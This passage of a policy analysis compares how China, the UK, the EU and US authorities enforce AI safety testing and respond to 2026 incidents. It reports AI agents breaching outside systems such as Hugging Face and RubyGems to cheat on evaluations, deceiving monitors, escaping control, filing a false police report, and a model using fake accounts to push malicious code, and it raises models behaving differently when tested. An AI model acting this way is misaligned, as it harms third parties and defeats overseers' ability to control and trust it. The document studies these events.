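Large companies have faced action mainly over labelling. China requires providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. In February 2026 the CAC concluded several investigations of platforms that had carried unlabelled material (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*). Two months later it acted against the video editor Jianying, the companion app Cat Box and the image generator Jimeng AI (GMT8 Press, *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms*, 2026). All three belong to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which had revenue of roughly $155 billion in 2024.

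The sanctions in April included interviews, correction orders and warnings, and the authorities also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Neither account mentions a fine on ByteDance or a suspension. ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, thus received milder treatment for three products in breach at once than a small writing website in Chongqing did. The faults were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

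The same month, the CAC began a national campaign against AI misuse, this time explicitly targeting companies that had not filed or registered their models. In the first phase, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to Yicai's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 had dealt with about 3,500. The 2026 total also covers weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, so it doesn't show how many companies had skipped an assessment.

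Some of the corrections involved testing. Officials in Zhejiang province had companies retest models repeatedly after changes to check that old faults had not returned. Yicai also reports that, among leading developers, MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek added checks for malicious samples in its training data. MiniMax's work comes closest to a frontier safety concern, though it guards against misuse and does not measure what the model can do.

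Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse, removes 5.6 million pieces of unlawful* (2026) reports that regulators dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps in the second phase. Four leading chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot, stayed online, but 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that regulators told their operators to check their own services and get better at blocking content harmful to minors.

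### Does suspension deter more than a fine?

There is a good case that suspending a service deters companies at least as much as a fine. A suspension starts without a judge, continues during an appeal and stops income from the service at once. It costs the regulator very little, and the company's loss grows with its sales, so it can exceed any fixed cap on fines in the Cybersecurity Law. The restrictions on DiDi's app began within days and lasted about 18 months, and the company probably feared new restrictions at least as much as another fine.

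The withdrawal of AI characters in July 2026 also supports this view, because two of China's largest technology companies removed a popular feature before anyone had penalised them under the new rules. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, linked the decision to long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person, according to 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). But the companies could do without this feature, and they kept their main assistants. A developer would find it much harder to give up its best model while competing with rivals.

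Article 21 weakens the deterrent for a first offence. Unless the circumstances are serious, regulators have to order a correction first, and can suspend the service only if the company refuses. A company could skip the assessment, wait for a summons, complete the assessment by the deadline and keep what it earned in between. Business groups in California proposed a similar rule that would give companies 60 days to correct a violation. In China, however, a company without a filing may struggle to get into an app store at all, so this strategy works better for companies that do a careless assessment than for those that skip it.

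The threat of suspension is also less credible against the largest services. Shutting down Doubao or Qwen, unlike suspending a small writing tool, would cut off a very large number of users, including businesses that have built products on them. Officials would also have to explain why they had cleared the service. They may prefer to demand a fix privately, which could work just as well but leaves no public record.

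The lack of public records makes deterrence hard to measure. The CAC publishes totals and a few examples, often without the company's name or the details of the fault, so outsiders can't work out how likely a sanction is. Secrecy might make some companies more careful, since they can't calculate what they could get away with. But companies also learn little from a rival's punishment, and the public can't tell whether regulators rarely find skipped assessments or settle them quietly.

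Even strong deterrence would mostly protect against risks that are not the main concern of frontier safety. Campaigns concentrate on false information, sexual content, impersonation and harm to minors. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark under development in July 2026 addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact). A company that fears suspension will therefore spend its effort on filters and labels. Those filters may also block some dangerous requests, but they don't show what the model could do without them.

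Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers have been preparing for that possibility. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) noted that technology was outpacing the law. China is not yet known to have sanctioned a developer for failing to test for a catastrophic risk.

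The government also wants its developers to succeed. In July 2026, a spokesman for the planning agency praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with a trillion parameters, and said downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion worldwide. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Regulators will therefore probably hesitate to suspend a leading laboratory over a missing test, especially if the model has done no visible harm.

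## The United Kingdom: testing without statutory enforcement

No British authority can punish a developer for refusing to let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test its model. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the Institute had more than 100 technical specialists.

AISI is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over a model or a document, fine anyone, or stop a release. When it set out its approach to testing in 2024, it called its work a secondary check and declined to certify any model as safe, so responsibility for releasing a model stays with the developer. If a company ignored a serious finding, AISI could warn ministers and perhaps publish the result, depending on any confidentiality agreement with the company.

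### The terms of access

AISI's access began with a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in June 2023, to give the UK early or priority access to their models for safety research. Leading developers and several governments endorsed testing before release at the Bletchley Park summit that November. But Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given AISI a model before release, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very hard to implement.

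Pre-release testing became more common later that year. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. The testers routinely got past Sonnet's safeguards with publicly known techniques, a weakness AISI had also found in other companies' models. AISI could not have delayed the release because of it.

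In 2025 the government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They cover cooperation with AISI and other matters, such as the use of AI in public services. They are not legally binding, so the government could not sue a company that broke its promise to share its models. The detailed terms of individual tests are mostly confidential.

AISI's access can be deep. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models trained not to refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse.

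### Why companies cooperate

AISI finds faults that companies want to fix. OpenAI said AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after AISI found a way around them. Developers get this work free from specialists who are hard to hire, some of whom know things about weapons or cyber attacks that a government won't share widely.

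That benefit has a limit, which depends mostly on timing. In the earlier invented example, a company gained $20 million by launching a month early. Waiting two weeks for AISI to finish would cost it about $9 million. It might still share the model, but it would probably set the launch date first and let AISI run whatever tests it could finish before then.

The government is also a customer of AI developers. Anthropic is helping to build an AI assistant for the government's website, and the Ministry of Justice has bought ChatGPT for its staff. A developer that wants more of this work has a reason to stay on good terms with ministers, though the government has not announced any rule that makes contracts depend on AISI testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for British firms that check AI models for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body to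 certify those firms. If infrastructure operators then bought only models that a certified firm had checked, a developer that refused testing would lose sales.

AISI can also put some pressure on developers by publishing its findings, but it has to do so sparingly, because a company that expects to be embarrassed may not share its next model. AISI's first trends report mostly described progress across many models instead of ranking companies.

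AISI sometimes disagrees with developers in public. During one of its evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were in a test. If they behaved well because they detected the test, that good behaviour may disappear in ordinary use. Nobody in the UK has the authority to settle the question or to make Anthropic act as if the worse explanation were true.

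### The Seoul commitments

The UK's closest equivalent to a written rule on capability testing is a set of public promises by AI companies. At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which the UK and South Korea co-hosted, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release, to define in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

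Some signatories did not keep even this last promise, which is the easiest to check. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. The other signatories faced some criticism but no penalty.

The commitments contain no specific promise to AISI. Signatories agree to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their home governments. The home government of Anthropic and OpenAI is the American one, so either company could show a model only to US testers and still claim to have kept its commitment. Signatories must also explain how, if at all, they involve outsiders.

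### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google, one of the signatories, made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025, without a report on its safety tests. A short model card followed about three weeks later, and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on children's rights online. The parliamentarians worried that other companies would come to treat safety reporting as optional.

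Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks involving AISI and other outside testers. Google had earlier described the March version as experimental and said it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

The parliamentarians had the better argument on substance. Anyone could use the model in March, and calling the release experimental did not make any dangerous capability less dangerous. Google's point about AISI answered only part of the complaint, since a company can truthfully say that AISI tested a model even if the test came after the release. But the parliamentarians would have struggled to prove a breach, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results and does not define "release".

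No official body had the job of deciding who was right, and Google paid no penalty. If a large developer did the same in California today, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, because SB 53 requires the report by the time the company releases the model. That sum would be trivial for Google, but a court would at least have to decide whether an "experimental" release counts.

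### How Washington interrupted access in 2026

The most serious test of the arrangement came on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although similar American organisations had received it. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British observers feared the review of frontier models would be left to Washington alone.

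The reason became clearer on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Outsiders could not check the policy against the White House's voluntary testing framework because the administration had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

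Two days before that report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously because in June the US had temporarily imposed export restrictions that stopped foreign users from using two of the company's models.

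The UK had no legal power to counter this, so it relied on persuasion. Officials raised the matter with developers at a gathering hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, and with the Americans at the United Nations. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

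Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption lasted nearly six weeks if measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Companies released several leading models in that time, so even a short gap can make AISI miss the period before release, when a finding is most useful.

### British laws with large fines

Several British regulators can impose far larger penalties on AI companies than any available in California or New York. The table compares three laws in force with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was still considering in early December 2026. Where the table gives two figures, the higher applies.

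| Law | Maximum fine | Conduct it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Failing to protect users from illegal content, or children from harmful content |
| UK data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Misusing personal data |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover | Misleading consumers or treating them unfairly |
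| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (proposed) | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Failing to meet security and incident-reporting duties for essential and digital services |

The Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, has the most obvious bearing on AI services. Its cap on fines is £1 billion for a company with £10 billion in qualifying revenue, whereas the EU AI Act's 3% cap would be £300 million on the same turnover. Ofcom can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a service in the UK.

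The Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites, and some of these use generative AI. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. Some chatbots fell outside the Act because their users interact only with the chatbot, and the government said in February that it would close this gap.

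Companies covered by the Act must assess the risk that users will meet illegal content or use the service to commit certain crimes. Ofcom can impose a large fine on a company that skips this safety assessment. But the assessment concerns a service and its users, so it does not require a developer to measure whether a model could help design a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. It also does not cover a model that the developer uses only internally. Closing the chatbot gap would bring more services under the Act without requiring developers to test for these dangerous capabilities.

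Consumer law might help in a narrower case. If a company falsely told British customers that AISI had tested a model, the Competition and Markets Authority could treat the claim as misleading, but a company that said nothing about testing would not be at risk.

Foreign companies can also resist British penalties. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring a request for information. By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyers had said it would not pay. A frontier developer with offices and customers in London would have much more to lose by refusing to pay, but collecting a large fine could still take years of litigation.

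### The promise of binding legislation

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech in July repeated the aim in softer words and named no bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November that a law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an independent public body. By June 2025 ministers had delayed the law by at least a year, according to the Guardian, and were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

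The UK had no such law in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed powers the country lacks, including powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, along with targeted rules for known risks and an international convention.

The government has moved further on cyber security. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. Members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). On October 12, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain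 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, though he had no power to require this.

A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. Smith also objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them.

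Both descriptions could be accurate, because the amendment leaves the details to later regulations, and the government plans to consult industry on them. If Smith is right about the powers, this would be the first British law that could penalise a developer for refusing a test. The law firm Hogan Lovells puts the bill's maximum fines at £17 million or 4% of global turnover. If these applied to AI developers, the percentage would be higher than the EU's.

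The amendment would still be an awkward basis for general capability testing. Smith expects developers to come under it as critical suppliers, for example because an energy company or data centre relies on their models. A developer with no such customers might not be covered. Ministers have also said its purpose is to manage cyber and loss-of-control risks, so tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons could well fall outside it.

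None of this was law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the bill was due back in the Lords on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Would legal powers improve the testing?

Defenders of the voluntary system argue that it gives AISI deeper and earlier access than a law would. There is real evidence for this. Companies have shared unreleased safeguards with AISI and explained how they work. Engineers do this more freely with colleagues than with investigators, and a developer that feared a fine might send lawyers to meetings that its researchers now attend. By early December 2026, AISI had been testing models before release for about two years, while the European Commission had yet to announce a compelled evaluation.

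Defenders also worry that heavier regulation would slow the arrival of new models in Britain, which Smith says has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure suggests that regulation may delay releases, but the UK's 7% arose without any frontier testing law, so other causes must account for much of the delay.

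Critics reply that this access lasts only while companies find it convenient, and the events of September support them. Anthropic had cooperated for years and had not fallen out with AISI, yet it withheld a model when its own government wanted it to. The critics' case is also stronger because regulators can have legal powers and still rely on cooperation, as the Commission does by preferring to start with informal dialogue. Parliament could give the power to compel access to a separate regulator, so AISI's researchers would not have to act as investigators.

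But a British access law might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to a group of American organisations, so a duty triggered by a UK release would not have applied. A broader duty could have forced Anthropic to choose between breaking British law and defying the White House, which had shown in June that it was willing to restrict exports of the company's models.

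## The 2026 agent incidents: how regulators used their powers

During 2026, AI agents that developers were still testing or training got into other organisations' computer systems. The EU, California and the US federal government responded, and their responses are the best evidence so far of how enforcement works in practice. They are an imperfect guide to how the testing rules are enforced, because the complaint was that developers tested dangerous models carelessly, not that they ran too few tests.

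### What happened

The first known case involved RubyGems, a public library of code for programmers. California alleges that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to it in May and June, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). RubyGems suspended new registrations from May 12 through May 16 and removed more than 500 packages. The state also alleges that agents made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki in those two months.

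By California's count, roughly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, whose logs show about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI made the incident public on July 21. In August it reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their evaluation tasks, which means they were cheating.

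Other developers then reported their own incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission during tests. On September 18, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise.

Further cases appear in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits filed against five developers. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. One Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got around a paywall to get vote counts from the state of Georgia. The Australian breach happened in June, but the government did not learn of it until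 September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### The missing EU report on RubyGems

OpenAI filed a report with the EU about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, September 2026) says that the Commission had acknowledged the omission and that the AI Act required the report.

It isn't certain that the Act did require it. Article 55 tells providers of GPAI models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Article 3 defines such an incident by its consequences, which must include at least one of the following:

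- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The RubyGems incident doesn't easily fit any of these. The library closed to new users for a few days and then reopened, so the disruption was reversible, and removing unwanted packages mostly takes volunteers' time. The definition covers harm that an incident led to, not harm it could have caused, so it wouldn't be enough for the Commission to point out that a great deal of software depends on such libraries and that tampering with one could do enormous damage.

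The Hugging Face incident isn't an obvious fit either, unless the agents reached personal data, which would bring in fundamental rights. OpenAI may have reported it because of the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter promise to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. A two-and-a-half-day intrusion into another company's servers clearly qualifies. Flooding a code library with packages might too, but OpenAI could argue that it was closer to spam.

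The developer first judges whether an event was serious, and it has an interest in deciding that an embarrassing one was not. The Commission can disagree only once it knows about the event. RubyGems itself noticed the flood of packages, but an outside victim may not know which company's agents were responsible, or even that agents were involved.

A fine would also be harder to justify because both incidents happened before August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine. OpenAI could argue that EU law does not allow a penalty for conduct that carried none at the time. The Commission could answer that a failure to report continues until the company files the report, so OpenAI was still in breach after August 2. That argument might work for the missing RubyGems report, but it would not apply to the security failures themselves, which were over by then.

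### Do the EU's powers reach a model in testing?

A wider dispute concerns models not yet on the market. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On this view, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of its agents while they were still experimental.

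Parts of the Act support the Commission's reading. Under Recital 114, providers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and a provider can learn this before training ends. The reading also makes practical sense, because a model with its safeguards removed for testing may be more dangerous than the version customers get.

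Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers read this exemption to mean the Act does not cover the incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market, and that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing.

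Article 2's exception for "testing in real world conditions" fits a planned field trial much better than an escape. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The agents attacked a real company, but OpenAI was trying to keep its test inside the laboratory.

The Commission could make a narrower argument that might be easier to defend. Once a company puts a model on the market, the Commission can ask whether the company managed the model's risks properly throughout development. That would cover an experimental version that later became a product, but not an experimental model that never launched, even though a developer could also have a serious accident with one.

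The importance of the dispute depends on which power the Commission wants to use. It can probably send requests for information however the dispute is resolved, because OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU and have to show how they manage risk. By October, the Commission had sent both companies binding requests. On October 9, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that, in its first requests to leading providers, the Commission had asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

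Market orders are much harder to apply, because the Commission cannot usefully order a company to withdraw a model it has never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and now uses another. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer has dealt with a safety problem. Such safeguards would do more to prevent another escape than recalling an existing product.

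Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. However, when reporters asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

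The lawyers' objection is strong enough that the Commission would take a real risk by fining OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident alone. The Court of Justice could settle the question only after the Commission made a decision and a company challenged it. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as an investigation of both companies. The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings or imposed a fine over any of the incidents by early December.

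### Why SB 53 did not cover Hugging Face

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was in force when the attack took place, but state officials said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face.

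The part of the definition about models that deceive their developer comes closer to applying. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive monitors. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but that exception might not apply if the models were being tested for something else, such as hacking skill.

The state would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause one, so a prosecutor could have argued that hundreds of agents attacking a company on their own initiative made a catastrophe more likely. It would have been a difficult first case, and officials evidently read the law more narrowly.

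SB 53's other duties apply whether or not an event meets the law's definition of an incident. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, the state could still have asked whether the company had broken any promise in its safety framework to keep experimental models isolated.

### The investigation and the subpoena

California attorney general Rob Bonta's office had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026) relays a Politico report that quoted Bonta as saying the office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The office was also watching whether other AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, most of which long predate frontier AI.

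In 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office cleared OpenAI's restructuring in return for a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the state could have another claim against it. No other frontier developer is known to have made a comparable agreement with California, so the state may not have this option against other companies.

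At the end of September, the California Attorney General's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of an investigation into incidents resulting from the company's operations and models, so the inquiry had already grown beyond Hugging Face.

California was disappointed by what OpenAI handed over, which it described as some publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of every incident it knows about.

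OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A "loss of control" could be anything from a brief, harmless connection to the internet to the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators would have had trouble getting this number from the reports that SB 53 requires, since most of these events presumably injured nobody.

California and the EU deal differently with a company that is reluctant to answer, as OpenAI was. The Commission can itself fine a provider for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. A state attorney general who receives incomplete answers to a subpoena generally has to ask a court to enforce it, and the company can contest how much it must produce. The attorney general can also sue, which requires both sides to exchange evidence under a judge's supervision. This may be one reason Bonta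 sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

### What California asked the court to do

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. In a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Attorney General Bonta accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The state argues the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and put them in a testing environment with exploitable flaws.

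The heading of the complaint cites two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a large number of people at once. The heading does not cite SB 53, and news reports on the suit describe no separate claim under it.

The state could still use SB 53 indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that break almost any other law, so the state could try to prove that OpenAI acted unlawfully by violating SB 53. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's ban on departing from a published safety framework. But internal policies aren't necessarily part of that framework, so the state would have to show that these ones were.

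The state's argument about deception is more conventional, since courts have decided many cases about companies that exaggerated the safety of a product. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. Bonta alleges that these statements misled the public and OpenAI's customers, because the company carried on testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The judge can rule on this argument without a special law on frontier AI and without deciding how dangerous a model has to be before its maker must test it.

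The nuisance claim is more ambitious. The state has to show that OpenAI's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with a right the public shares. OpenAI could say that an attack on one company concerns only those two companies. The state answers that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time.

Courts have split on such broad uses of nuisance law. California cities and counties used it successfully against companies that had promoted lead paint. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

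### The remedies

Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct the state calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking damages, but the title of the complaint lists an injunction, abatement (ending the nuisance or paying someone else to end it), civil penalties and other equitable relief.

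The injunction probably matters most. A court could order OpenAI to isolate its experimental models better, monitor them continuously or bring in outside inspectors, and could punish disobedience as contempt. SB 53 itself provides for none of this. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction before trial if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would do harm, so the first binding change could come within months.

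Recovering OpenAI's profits would be harder because experimental models earn nothing during testing. The state would have to estimate how much OpenAI gained by testing quickly and cheaply, for instance through an earlier launch, and OpenAI would dispute the estimate.

The civil penalty is at most $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's cap of $1 million for one. As under SB 53, a lot depends on how the court counts:

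| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading statement (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

Counting every agent action as a violation seems hard to justify, because the law punishes business practices and OpenAI made far fewer than 17,600 decisions. Counting misleading statements has better support. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related false advertising law, and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total in 2022. To use this approach against OpenAI, the state would have to prove that the company's statements about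 its testing were misleading and show how many people they reached.

So the older law could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53, even though its penalty for each violation is much smaller. But if the judge counts only a handful of violations, OpenAI could pay very little.

### OpenAI's response and the other lawsuits

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which appears to conflict with the state's account of the subpoena.

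Pusateri is right that OpenAI was not alone, given what Google and Anthropic have reported. This is a weak legal defence, since a company can't excuse an unsafe practice by showing that its competitors do the same. It may matter more when the judge decides what to order. If no developer knows how to contain such agents reliably, an order to contain them perfectly would in effect ban testing them.

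The four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law on November 12, four days before the state did. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The non-profits want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so the non-profits sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which private plaintiffs can use if the conduct cost them money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff and resources to deal with the problem. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties, though, and a judge would probably be very reluctant to halt development at five companies under a general consumer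 law.

Other states had already used general law to address harm from chatbots. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June for releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, and at least eight states had cases against the company by November. Those cases mostly concern harm to users. California's case is unusual because the agents were not yet a product and their victims were not OpenAI's customers.

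### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also relied on a general law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The investigation had begun in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

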